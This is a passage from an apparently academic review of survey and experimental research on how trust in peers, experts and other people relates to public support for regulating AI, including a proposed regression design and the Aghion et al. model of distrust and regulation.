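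Palm and colleagues also did not measure support for regulation. Their closest question was whether scientists should understand every future problem before they release more AI applications, which they used as a predictor of concern. People who agreed were more concerned about AI and less keen on its development. The researchers report how this view and trust in science each relate to views of AI, but not how they relate to each other, which they could check.

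In the survey by Bullock and colleagues, each extra point of perceived risk went with about 0.47 points more support for slowing AI. If concern in the study by Palm and colleagues works the same way, the people most optimistic about science would be about half a point (1.02 × 0.47) less in favour of a slowdown than the least optimistic. This is only a guess at the size, because the surveys used different questions in different years. It also leaves out any effect that doesn't depend on concern, such as believing scientists who call for regulation.

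Another question about experts in the Spanish study gave a result in the opposite direction. Miranda Olivares and colleagues asked whether it is better for experts, rather than the government, to decide what is best for the country. Each extra point of agreement on a seven-point scale went with 0.139 points more support for AI regulation on the scale from 0 to 10, or about 0.8 points between the lowest and highest levels of agreement. This question doesn't measure source trust either, since it is about who should govern. People may agree with it because they admire experts or because they are fed up with politicians.

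In the United States, people who are more optimistic about science tend to worry less about AI, while in Spain, people who want experts in charge tend to support regulation more. These results are compatible, because a person can be relaxed about AI and still want specialists to supervise it. But neither study measured whether people believe what AI researchers tell them about risk, and that belief would have to matter for researchers' warnings to change support for regulation.

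### Cultural values before ChatGPT

Some older work suggests that people's general outlook shapes their views on AI regulation. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers in spring 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. The technology workers were studying for an online master's degree at Georgia Tech and had just finished a course on AI. Most worked in software or computing, but only about 12% worked directly on AI.

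The researchers measured four values: individualism, a preference for equality between social groups, a general dislike of risk, and scepticism about technology. They fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several regressions at once and lets the outcome of one be a predictor in another. In their model, background traits and values affect how much benefit people expect from AI, and all three affect support for using AI, managing it carefully and having the government regulate it.

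Values mattered much more for support for government regulation of AI than for support for its use. Without the direct effects of values, the model explained 8% of the differences in support for regulation, down from 20%, and 46% of the differences in support for use, down from 47%. Expected benefit was strongly linked to support for use but had little link to support for regulation.

Older and more conservative respondents expected less benefit from AI and were less keen on its use, but they were also less in favour of government regulation. City dwellers and people with higher incomes expected to gain more from AI and were more likely to want regulation. People who like AI therefore do not always oppose rules, and distrust of a technology does not lead people to support regulating it if they dislike government rules.

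The technology workers were more enthusiastic about AI than the public by 1.17 points on a five-point scale, but the two groups' support for government regulation differed by only 0.02 points. Pew's 2024 comparison of experts and the public showed the same pattern.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did not measure trust in any source or institution. The closest items are in their score for scepticism about technology, which includes the view that new technologies are more about profits than improving lives. They also note that models with the arrows in a different order could fit the data equally well. The study therefore suggests that any test of trust should also measure people's general views on government and technology, since the effects of those views could otherwise be mistaken for effects of trust.

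### The missing test

The table shows what each study includes that bears on the question of peers and experts.

| | Peers | Experts | Perceived risk | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues | no | no | yes | slowing AI, bans |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | no | no | yes | AI requires regulation |
| Cremaschi and colleagues | talked with friends | no | fear of losing control | legal requirements |
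| Miranda Olivares and colleagues | no | preference for rule by experts | no | regulation to prevent risks |
| Palm and colleagues | no | optimism about science | as an outcome | no |
| O’Shaughnessy and colleagues | no | no | expected benefit instead | careful management, government regulation |

No study in the table combines trust in peers, trust in experts and support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about interpersonal trust but did not include it as a predictor in their model of support.

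The regression that would fill the gap is simple to write down:

S = b₀ + b₁P + b₂E + b₃R + cX + e

Each letter stands for something that a survey could measure, or for a number that the regression estimates:

- S is a person's support for regulation, preferably with separate scores for mild measures, such as safety tests, and for strict ones, such as a ban.
- P is trust in peers to tell the truth about the risks of AI. The survey should name the peers, since friends and neighbours may get different answers.
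- E is trust in experts to tell the truth about the same risks, with separate questions for researchers at universities and at companies.
- R is perceived risk.
- X stands for the controls: age, sex, education, party, trust in government and in AI companies, and views on state intervention. The c stands for their coefficients.
- b₀ is a constant, and e is whatever the model leaves unexplained about a person.

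The coefficient b₁ is the difference in support between people who differ by one point in trust in peers but are alike in trust in experts, perceived risk and the controls. The coefficient b₂ is the corresponding difference for trust in experts. If b₁ were negative and b₂ positive, people who trusted their peers more would tend to want fewer rules, and people who trusted experts more would tend to want more.

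Researchers should run the regression both with and without perceived risk (R). If trust affects support by changing how dangerous AI seems, leaving out R shows the full link between trust and support, and including R removes the part that runs through perceived risk. Researchers who report only the version with R might conclude that trust doesn't matter when it affects support entirely through perceived risk.

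Even this regression could miss a real effect, because b₁ could come out at zero if the influence of worried friends and that of relaxed friends cancel out. The survey should therefore also ask what people think their friends and the experts believe. Suppose W runs from −1 for "my friends think AI is safe" to +1 for "my friends think AI is dangerous", and V does the same for experts. The model then becomes

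S = b₀ + b₁P + b₂E + b₃R + b₄(P × W) + b₅(E × V) + b₆W + b₇V + cX + e

If b₄ is positive, trust in friends is associated with more support for regulation when the friends are worried than when they are relaxed. Comparing b₄ with b₅ would show whether worried friends or worried experts make more of a difference.

The survey would have to be fairly large. Suppose that P, E and S are in standard deviations, that trust in peers and trust in experts have a correlation of 0.4, and that the simpler model explains 30% of the differences in support. The standard error of the difference between b₁ and b₂ is then

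√(2 × (1 − 0.3) / (n × (1 − 0.4)))

With n = 1,000 respondents this is 0.048, so chance could easily produce a difference of up to 0.09. The plain question on trust in government in the survey by Bullock and colleagues had a coefficient of about that size. Researchers would need about 2,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.08, and many more to compare b₄ with b₅. This is feasible, since Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed almost five times as many.

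### Party, education and reverse causation

A study could find that people who trust AI scientists want more regulation even if trust has no effect on their views, because Democrats are more likely than Republicans both to trust these scientists and to want regulation.

Party differences alone would produce only a small correlation between trust in scientists who study AI and support for regulation. When two things are related only because they share a cause, their correlation equals the product of each one's correlation with that cause. In Edelman's 2025 poll, Democrats and Republicans differed by 14 points in trust in these scientists, and in Navigator's 2026 poll they differed by 13 points in wanting more regulation. If the parties are equal in size, each gap corresponds to a correlation with party of about 0.14, and the product is about 0.02. Replacing Navigator's gap with the widest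 in the 2026 polls, 24 points, still gives a figure below 0.04, so a much stronger correlation would need another explanation.

University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026), on the survey by Eom and colleagues, reports that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differs by party, but says that AI is not a polarised issue. Palm and colleagues found that party made no significant difference to concern about AI. Bullock and colleagues found that conservative Americans were slightly more in favour of bans in 2023, but this link was no longer significant once the analysis included perceived risk.

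Yang and colleagues found that the link between trust and support for AI differs in strength or direction between liberals and conservatives. An average across all Americans could therefore describe neither group well. Researchers would have to estimate the effects of trust separately for each group, because adding party as a control does not solve this problem.

Education could also create a false link between trust and support for regulation, since educated people tend to be more trusting and, in the seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed, were more in favour of regulating AI. But in the American and Spanish surveys education made no significant difference to support, so it probably could not produce much of a link there. Researchers can also easily measure education and hold it constant.

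Unmeasured traits are harder to control for. Some people are suspicious by temperament and may therefore distrust scientists, fear AI and dislike government. Asking whether most people can be trusted partly captures this suspicion, which is one reason to include the question among the controls.

Reverse causation, in which people come to trust the researchers who already agree with them, is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out with a single survey. Adding more controls does not help, because such a survey cannot establish whether trust or support for regulation came first.

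Surveying the same people twice would help. Researchers could measure trust, perceived risk and support, wait six months, and measure them again. They could then estimate

S₂ = b₀ + aS₁ + b₁P₁ + b₂E₁ + cX + e,

where the small numbers mark the first and second survey. Because the model includes earlier support (S₁), b₂ shows whether people who trusted experts at the start became more supportive than others who began with the same views. Researchers should also run the reverse regression, to see whether people who supported regulation at the start came to trust experts more. If only the reverse link appears, people are probably choosing experts who agree with them.

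## Trust in other people in general and the demand for rules

The belief that most people can be trusted would be a sensible control in that regression, but it may also affect support for AI regulation directly. Some economists have concluded that people who distrust strangers want more rules of every kind. If so, people who trust their neighbours might want less AI regulation even if they have never talked to them about AI.

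### Why people might want rules from officials they distrust

Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010), in *Regulation and Distrust*, wanted to explain why people in countries with bad governments often ask for more government. In their model, distrust creates a demand for regulation, and regulation in turn discourages people from becoming trustworthy. The model has three stages:

1. Families raise their children to be civic or uncivic. Each person then finds out how much a business of their own would earn, which is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. People without a business earn 0. A civic person's business harms nobody. An uncivic person's business pollutes or cheats and costs society an amount e, which is more than 1 and so more than the business can earn.
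2. Everyone votes on whether to regulate who may open a business.
3. If regulation wins, officials decide on each application. They are ordinary members of the public, so they are as civic as everyone else, and they can't tell which applicants are harmful. Civic officials turn everybody down. Uncivic officials sell permission for a bribe, which civic applicants refuse to pay.

The most profitable bribe is 1/2. If an official asks for b, only uncivic applicants who would earn more than b will pay. Their share is 1 − b, and b × (1 − b) is largest when b is 1/2.

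Let α be the share of civic people. The average gain per person is then

without regulation: 1/2 − (1 − α) × e

with regulation: (1 − α)² × 1/2 × (3/4 − e)

Without regulation, everyone opens a business and earns 1/2 on average, and the uncivic owners do harm. With regulation, a business can open only if the applicant and the official are both uncivic, which happens with probability (1 − α)². Only half of those applicants can afford the bribe, and the ones who can earn 3/4 on average and do harm e.

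Suppose that e is 2 and that 50 of 100 people are civic. Without regulation, the 100 businesses earn 50 in total and cause 100 in harm, a net loss of 50. With regulation, 12.5 businesses open on average, earning about 9 and causing 25 in harm, a net loss of about 16. Regulation cuts the loss by about two-thirds, even though half of the officials take bribes. The table gives the total for other shares of civic people.

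| Civic people out of 100 | Total without regulation | Total with regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −150 | −62.5 |
| 50 | −50 | −15.6 |
| 73 | −4 | −4.6 |
| 90 | 30 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 |

Society does better with regulation than without it until about 73 of 100 people are civic. Regulation helps even when every official is corrupt, because the bribe keeps out half of the harmful businesses. People in such a society would also want more control, since stopping all business would raise society's total from a loss to 0. They can therefore ask for more regulation even when they know officials are corrupt, because they expect unregulated businesses to be worse.

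The last part of the model explains why distrust persists and why a society ends up at one of two extremes, either uncivic and regulated or civic and unregulated. Under regulation, uncivic people can run businesses and take bribes, while civic people do neither. When half the population is civic, uncivic people are better off by 0.19 on average, with about two-thirds of that coming from bribes. Families therefore raise uncivic children, so the distrust turns out to be justified and the rules stay. Without regulation there are no bribes to collect, and the model gives civic people a tiny advantage in business, so families raise civic children and nobody sees a need for rules.

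Aghion and colleagues describe many of their assumptions as extremely strong. The most important one here is that officials cannot tell good businesses from bad, so regulation means shutting nearly everyone out. Many proposed AI rules, such as safety tests, are meant to make that distinction. If the tests worked, a trusting society would lose much less by having them, and trust would be a weaker reason to oppose regulation.

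### Strong across countries, weak across people

Aghion and colleagues first compared up to 57 countries, using the World Values Survey's question on whether most people can be trusted. Distrust alone accounts for 32% of the differences between countries in how many steps it takes to open a business legally (on a logarithmic scale), and 11% of the differences in how rigid employment law is. Among countries with similar income, education and population, opening a business takes about 15% more steps where distrust is 10 points higher. The pattern does not hold among poor countries. The researchers point to former communist countries, which had high distrust and little regulation, and suggest they were still adjusting.

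Differences between individuals in the same country are much smaller. On a scale from 1 to 10 for whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for people, those who distrust others scored 0.16 higher. With more than 73,000 respondents, the difference is clearly not due to chance, but it is less than 2% of the scale. On whether competition is harmful, those who distrust other people scored 0.10 higher, and those who distrust major companies scored 0.39 higher.

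The model's oddest prediction is that people who distrust the government still want more government. The researchers tested this with a 2006 survey of 28 former communist countries. People who distrusted the government were 3 percentage points more likely than others to say that a planned economy may sometimes be preferable to a market economy, and those who distrusted other people were 4 points more likely. This supports the prediction only loosely, because someone who misses the old system can want a planned economy without wanting to give the present government more power.

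The evidence that regulation affects trust is weaker. The researchers treated the end of communism as a sudden loosening of state control, which in a low-trust society should increase corruption and distrust. Between 1990 and 2000, acceptance of bribery rose by 7.7 points more in former communist countries than in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Distrust of other people rose by only 2.5 points more, a difference that could be due to chance. The rise in distrust was clearer among the young, as the model predicts. But these countries were also changing their governments, laws and jobs in the same decade, so the effect of regulation is hard to isolate.

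### Trusting the state more than companies

People who distrust strangers may also distrust officials, which would give them less reason to want officials in charge. Pitlik and Kouba tested this in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?* (working paper 2014, journal article 2015), using surveys of over 100,000 people in 37 OECD and European Union countries from 1990 to 2008. They combined three questions, on state ownership of business, government responsibility and competition, into one score for support for intervention, from 0 to 1.

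General trust by itself had no detectable link with the score, perhaps partly because two opposing associations offset each other. People who trusted others had more confidence in major companies, which went with less support for intervention, and more confidence in the state, which went with slightly more support.

General trust did matter in combination with these other attitudes. Let D be a person's confidence in the state minus their confidence in major companies, each measured from 0 to 1. On a 100-point version of the support score, the estimated difference between people who trust others and people who don't is

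−0.4 + 5.2 × D

For someone with complete confidence in companies and none in the state, trusting other people goes with 5.6 points less support for intervention. For someone with complete confidence in the state and none in companies, it goes with 4.8 points more. The idea that distrust increases demand for regulation therefore holds only for people who have less confidence in the state than in companies, or about the same in both.

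These are extreme cases, and most people's D is close to zero. At a D of −0.25, the difference is under 2 points. The formula also implies that people who trust others respond about twice as strongly to a gap between the state and companies as people who don't. Perhaps trusting people rely on the state when they think well of it, while wary people hesitate to rely on anybody.

Support for intervention was also much more strongly linked to confidence in companies than to confidence in the state. One standard deviation more confidence in companies went with 0.12 standard deviations less support, while one standard deviation more confidence in the state went with 0.02 more. On slowing AI, Bullock and colleagues found links in the same directions, but the two were similar in strength.

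An average of zero can also hide differences at the extremes. *Radical Distrust* (Pitlik and Rode, 2019) used up to 190,000 responses from 68 democracies and found that trusting people have more moderate views on government intervention and redistribution. If the same holds for AI, trusting people might be less likely to want either a ban or no rules at all. A question about whether there should be "more" regulation would not detect this.

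### General trust and the perceived risk of technology

Siegrist, Gutscher and Earle (2005), in *Perception of risk*, surveyed a random sample of 388 people in Switzerland about a range of hazards. They separated general trust from general confidence, the conviction that everything is under control, and found that people high in either saw less risk. They interpret this as trust influencing how much risk people see, but a single survey cannot rule out that people who see danger everywhere become less trusting.

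For AI, this would mean that trusting people want fewer rules because they see less to worry about. The size of the effect would depend on how strongly general trust is related to perceived AI risk. Suppose one standard deviation more general trust goes with 0.2 standard deviations less perceived risk. Bullock and colleagues found a link of 0.49 between perceived risk and support for slowing AI, so support would be lower by 0.2 × 0.49, or about 0.1 standard deviations. A survey of about 800 people would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small.

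It is uncertain whether the relationship carries over to AI. According to *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model*, a 2007 analysis of earlier studies found that the strength of the link between trust and perceived risk depends mainly on how morally important people think the issue is and how much they know about it. Both have probably changed for AI since 2005, when few people had knowingly used it.

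### Applying the idea to AI

In the background to their report on American opinion, finished at the end of 2019, Zhang and Dafoe cited the Swiss study, Aghion and colleagues, and Pitlik and Kouba. They read Pitlik and Kouba as showing that people prefer regulation if they trust the government more than major companies. They thought that reactions to genetically modified food and nanotechnology supported this, and that AI was similar because the public has to rely on specialists to judge the risks.

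In a 2018 survey, 41% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public interest, and 26% had as much in the federal government. Given that gap, Pitlik and Kouba's reasoning implies that Americans who trust other people should want slightly less regulation of AI than those who don't. But their formula is based on questions about the economy as a whole, and it predicts a difference of only a point or two out of 100.

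General trust may not matter as much for AI as it does for small businesses. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, business owners are a cross-section of the public, so distrust of strangers is distrust of business owners. But a handful of companies build the most powerful AI systems, and someone who trusts strangers can still distrust those companies. General trust seems more relevant to misuse, such as scams and fake videos, because anybody can misuse AI in these ways. A person who distrusts strangers has an obvious reason to want rules on who may use a voice-cloning tool.

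The case for regulation is also stronger when the possible harm is greater. If e is 10 instead of 2 in the example, regulation is better for society until about 95 of 100 people are civic, up from 73. If a technology lets one reckless developer do enormous damage, the model implies that even very trusting people should want regulation. That might help explain why such large majorities of Americans support AI rules.

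### Why countries and individuals can differ

*On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) compared 38 countries and found that those with higher general trust tended to have lower trust in AI (a correlation of −0.346). This might suggest that distrust of people makes AI more attractive. The data on general trust came from the World Values Survey, and the data on trust in AI came from a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. That study surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

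In the paper's interpretation, AI can be a substitute where people and institutions seem untrustworthy. For example, someone who expects an official to want a bribe may prefer to deal with a machine. This is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. Squaring −0.346 gives 0.12, so general trust accounts for about 12% of the differences between countries. With only 38 countries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.60 to −0.03. Poorer countries often have low general trust, and people there may welcome AI for other reasons, such as the hope of faster growth. People in different countries also understand "most people" differently.

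Even a reliable pattern across countries need not hold for the people in them. Take two invented countries with 100 people each:

| | Trusting country | Distrustful country |
|---|---|---|
| People who trust others | 60 | 20 |
| Of these, trust AI | 30 (50%) | 16 (80%) |
| People who distrust others | 40 | 80 |
| Of these, trust AI | 12 (30%) | 48 (60%) |
| **All who trust AI** | **42** | **64** |

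In the distrustful country, 64% of people trust AI, compared with 42% in the trusting one. But within each country, people who trust others are 20 percentage points more likely to trust AI. Something else about the distrustful country makes people there more likely to trust AI, whether or not they trust others, and this outweighs the effect of individual trust.

Findings on individuals are mixed so far. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Beyond the machine*, surveyed 3,235 people in Britain and Japan in November 2024. In both countries, people who trusted others were more likely to trust AI, even after the researchers controlled for other attitudes and background traits. This is the opposite of the pattern seen when comparing countries. People who trusted government or university scientists also tended to trust AI more.

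Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, expected the reverse, because people who think well of others have less reason to replace them with machines. They measured general trust among 923 Swiss adults in March 2025, using questions similar to those in the 2005 study, which Siegrist also led. More trusting people were slightly less likely to agree with statements such as "AI is trustworthy" or that AI can assess the consequences of its actions, which fits the substitution idea. But they were also slightly less likely to believe that AI can intentionally do bad things or give wrong advice. Michel and Siegrist suggest that trusting people may not expect programmers to build such systems.

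The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. Pickering and colleagues asked how far people trust various uses of AI, while most of the Swiss questions on trust in AI were about what it can do. The second Swiss result is more relevant to regulation. It hints that trusting people are less afraid of malicious AI, as the 2005 study would suggest, though the link is small. Neither study examined whether trust is related to support for rules.

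### The nearest test for AI policy

The closest study, *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2024, updated June 2026), has surveyed Americans daily since April 2024. Each day, 11 people on the survey website Prolific rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. They also answer the usual question on whether most people can be trusted. By the end of May 2026 the survey had 8,551 respondents.

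Trusting and wary respondents both supported AI development on average, with mean scores of 1.11 and 0.89. The gap of 0.22 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small next to the gap of 0.67 between men and women. It is about the same as the difference associated with one extra point on a 0-to-10 scale of willingness to take risks. Jones suggests that the link with trust may be stronger than it appears, because respondents had to choose between two answers on trust.

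Less trusting people were slightly more cautious about development. If people who support development also tend to oppose regulation, this result agrees in direction with Aghion and colleagues. It is also similar in size to their individual results. Prolific's users are volunteers who are comfortable online, so both averages may be higher than in the whole population.

No published study appears to relate general trust directly to support for AI rules. The data that Jones publishes would allow a rough test. Nearly 6,000 respondents explained their answers in writing, and many of them called for government regulation. Researchers could compare how often wary and trusting respondents did so.

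### Trusting neighbours and believing them

General trust and source trust can have opposite effects on the same person's support for regulation. Someone who thinks her neighbours are decent may see little need for rules on what they do with AI. If she also believes those neighbours when they tell her that AI is dangerous, she may want tight control of the companies that build it. Edelman's high American figures for trust in friends and family measure belief in what they say, so the argument about distrust and regulation does not apply to those figures.

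The two kinds of trust probably go together, so a study that measures only one can easily underestimate its effect. Suppose that one standard deviation more general trust lowers support for AI rules by 0.10 standard deviations, that one more of trust in what worried friends say raises it by 0.10, and that the two kinds of trust have a correlation of 0.3. A study that measures only general trust would then find an effect of −0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 = −0.07, and one that measures only trust in friends' views would find +0.07. A survey that averaged the two into a single score for "trust in people" would find no link.

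## Experiments that change who speaks or what is said

Unlike surveys of trust, survey experiments that vary the speaker or the message can show whether people change their minds when they hear from a source they say they trust. In the few experiments of this kind on AI, the message has mattered much more than the speaker. But no published experiment seems to have had a friend or neighbour deliver a message about AI, so the evidence on speakers is nearly all about scientists, journalists and machines.

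### A scientist or a news outlet

The most relevant experiment is about AI's effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI saves energy, and two read how much electricity it uses. Within each pair, one group's text came from a scientist and the other's from a news outlet. The fifth group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions on scales from −100 to +100, including one about how likely they were to support stricter environmental regulation of AI companies.

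The table shows how far each text moved the average answer, compared with the group that read nothing.

| Change in points | Scientist | News outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI is good for the environment, after good news | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| The same belief, after bad news | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| Support for regulation, after good news | about −2.5 | −6.0 |
| Support for regulation, after bad news | +7.6 | about +3.3 |

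The two figures marked "about" are inferred. Bad news raised support for regulation by 5.4 points overall and by 7.6 points when it came from a scientist. If the groups were equal in size, it must have raised support by about 3.3 points when it came from a news outlet.

Brodeur and colleagues report that the messenger made almost no difference to what people believed about AI and the environment. It affected only one of their many outcomes, people's interest in an AI-enabled fridge.

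The experiment was too small to show whether a warning from a scientist raises support for regulation more than one from a news outlet. The scientist's warning raised support by about 4 points more, but the margin of error on that difference is roughly 6 points either way. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 9 points, which is larger than the effect of the warning itself. So people may well respond more to a scientist's call for caution, and this experiment could easily have missed it.

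The contrast between the speakers was also weak. The news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so a reader who trusts scientists had reason to believe both versions.

### Six sources in China

Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an April 2026 experiment in China in which 635 adults each looked for 40 seconds at a mock post on the social network Weibo about a risk of AI. The post came from an AI, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or a popular science commentator. Half of the posts described a visible risk and half an invisible one.

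Zhang measured how credible people found the post, how much they feared AI, and their trust in AI and in science before and after. The study did not measure support for regulation. The raw data have been public since June, but no article reporting the results seems to have appeared.

The experiment has about 106 people per source, so two sources would have to differ by at least 0.4 standard deviations or so for it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could therefore find only fairly large messenger effects. Because the data include both credibility and fear, researchers could still use them to check whether the sources that people found most credible also frightened them most, or whether people rated scientists as more credible but reacted to every post in much the same way.

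### An expert's label on the same words

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether attributing a message to an expert makes it more persuasive. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four policies: research on geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate), drug imports, pay for college athletes, or making social media platforms liable for content. An AI model wrote all the messages. Some people were told that an expert AI had written theirs, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

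Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose about 1 point more among people told the author was a human expert than in either of the other groups, a difference well within chance. The gap between the human and AI labels was probably no more than 2.9 points, which rules out a large effect. Most people believed the labels (89% of those told the author was a human and 95% of those told it was an AI), so disbelief can't explain the result.

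The 9.74-point change is harder to interpret than the comparison between labels. Everyone read a message, so there is no group to show how much support would have changed without one. Some people may have given higher answers the second time because they guessed what the researchers wanted. Gallegos and colleagues also chose four policies on which few people had firm views, which makes people easier to persuade, and none of the policies was about regulating AI.

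The label might matter more when a message challenges what people already think. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more receptive to arguments against their own position when they thought an AI had written them. Perhaps they suspected a human opponent of having an agenda.

Another set of experiments suggests why the speaker's expertise adds so little. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems persuaded people more than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did, apparently because they supplied more information faster. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached human experts were just as persuasive. A well-informed friend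 with time to talk might therefore persuade someone more than a famous scientist who says a single sentence, though nobody has tested this on AI policy.

### Fellow citizens, neighbours and friends

The closest test of peer influence is in Boston College's *Mobilizing action* (2026), which describes four experiments with about 55,000 Americans. In two of them, people chose between policies or products that differed in whether scientists, ordinary citizens, government bodies or private companies supported or opposed them. The choices included AI policies, climate policies, vaccines and electric cars. The other two measured behaviour, through donations to a data privacy charity and responses to Facebook adverts for energy-saving appliances.

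People were more likely to back a solution that scientists and ordinary citizens supported than one that government or business leaders supported. Joint support from scientists and citizens was the most persuasive, even when government and companies were opposed, and this held for supporters of both parties. Boston College does not report effect sizes or rank scientists against citizens, so it is unclear which group people follow when the two disagree.

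"Ordinary citizens" are also a much wider group than peers, and learning that most Americans support a rule is different from hearing a neighbour argue for it. The result still suggests that the opinions of people without expertise can influence views on AI policy, and a friend's opinion might have more influence. The researchers plan to repeat the study in countries with different levels of trust to test whether the most persuasive group is the one people trust most.

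In a study of health news rather than AI policy, *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) showed people headlines, half of them false, along with the verdicts of earlier participants and one supposed expert. Some people also saw an AI's verdict, which influenced them more than the expert's did. They gave their peers' opinions slightly less weight when those agreed with the AI, perhaps because they assumed their peers were copying it.

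This is still not a clean comparison of peers and experts, because the researchers randomly assigned the AI's verdict rather than the choice between a peer and an expert. The peers were also strangers. A 2019 experiment on home heating by Hafner and colleagues, which Brodeur and colleagues cite, compared four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. The messenger made no difference, but the way the message presented the choice had a substantial effect.

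Much of the case for peers as messengers comes from election research, which has found since the 1940s that personal contact with respected members of a community strongly influences how people vote. Those contacts involve repeated conversations with someone the voter knows, which a byline in a survey experiment does not reproduce. The small messenger effects above are therefore weak evidence that real friends have little influence.

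### Expert agreement and party loyalty

A message can report that most experts agree instead of giving one expert's view. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* pools 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, and finds that a single such message raises people's estimates of how much scientists agree.

Telling people what experts agree on changes their views on policy much less than it changes their perception of the consensus. When researchers told people in 27 countries about the consensus that humans cause climate change, misperceptions of that consensus fell by 0.47 standard deviations. Belief in climate change rose by only 0.06 to 0.10 and worry by about 0.05, and support for public action did not rise directly.

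*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), the only such test on AI, reports two experiments in which consensus messages favourable to AI increased support for AI research. The messages worked indirectly, by making people think that scientists agreed, which made them more hopeful and positive about AI. The published summary mentions no measure of support for regulation.

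A consensus message about danger would be harder to write truthfully, because AI experts disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe. Campaigners could more safely report experts' views on regulation, such as Pew's finding that 56% of AI experts worry more about too little regulation than too much. But that is a modest majority, and people who had assumed that nearly all experts want more regulation might lower their estimate after hearing it.

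Party endorsements on AI are largely untested too. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws. Each respondent read about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one of three positions on AI, and said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. This is close to the reverse of an experiment on party cues, which would describe the same AI rule to everyone, vary which party backs it, and measure support for the rule.

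Harris voters favoured Democrats who would make AI companies liable for harm to children, and Trump voters favoured Republicans who would do the same. This shows that a position on AI can help a candidate, but it doesn't show whether a party can change its voters' minds about AI.

Party cues may have been weak so far because neither party had a settled position. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of American legislators, found that early AI policy lacked established partisan cues and had broad support from both parties. If the parties take opposite sides, party endorsements could matter much more than these early results suggest.

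Toscano and Stone also showed people statements about AI without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI developers to cultivate moral discernment, 44% with the Republican senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man, and 32% with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation. This was only half of a messenger experiment, because no second random group saw the same statements with the names attached. The difference in agreement between the two groups would have measured each speaker's effect.

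### What a warning changes

The content of a message clearly changes people's opinions. Palm and colleagues ran an experiment in May 2024, and the 1,330 Americans whose views on science and AI they analysed were almost certainly its control group, which read only a short definition of AI. Another 829 people read a mock news article about AI's benefits for health, jobs, public safety and education, and 877 read one of similar length about its risks in the same areas.

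The table shows the results alongside those of Brodeur and colleagues and gives every change as a percentage of the length of the answer scale.

| | Change in beliefs about AI's effects | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Palm and colleagues, benefits | +6.7 | no significant change |
| Palm and colleagues, risks | −13.3 | +3.5 |
| Brodeur and colleagues, good news | +10.3 | −2.1 (not significant) |
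| Brodeur and colleagues, bad news | −14.7 | +2.7 |

In both experiments, a single negative text made beliefs about AI more negative by about 14% of the scale and raised support for regulation by about 3%. Support for regulation therefore changed only about a fifth to a quarter as much as beliefs did. One reason may be that many people already wanted regulation, which left less room for an increase.

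These results suggest that a correlation found in an earlier survey overstates how much a change in perceived risk changes support for rules. Bullock and colleagues found that each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.47 points more support for slowing AI. The article about risks worsened beliefs by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, which at that rate would raise support by 0.38 points, but support rose by 0.21. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions.

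People who read about AI's risks became less optimistic about science, by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale. So the link Palm and colleagues found between optimism about science and less worry about AI may exist partly because people's views of AI shape their views of science.

A flaw in the design may have affected all these figures. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so impatient people remained only in that group.

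The subject of a message also affects how people react to AI. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) had 1,491 Americans read about recent advances in medicine, language and dating that either did or did not involve AI. People trusted the AI advances less in all three fields, and the gap was smallest in medicine and largest in dating. Unlike most of the other experiments, this one used a randomly selected panel, but it measured trust in the advances rather than support for regulation.

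### Extinction or lost jobs

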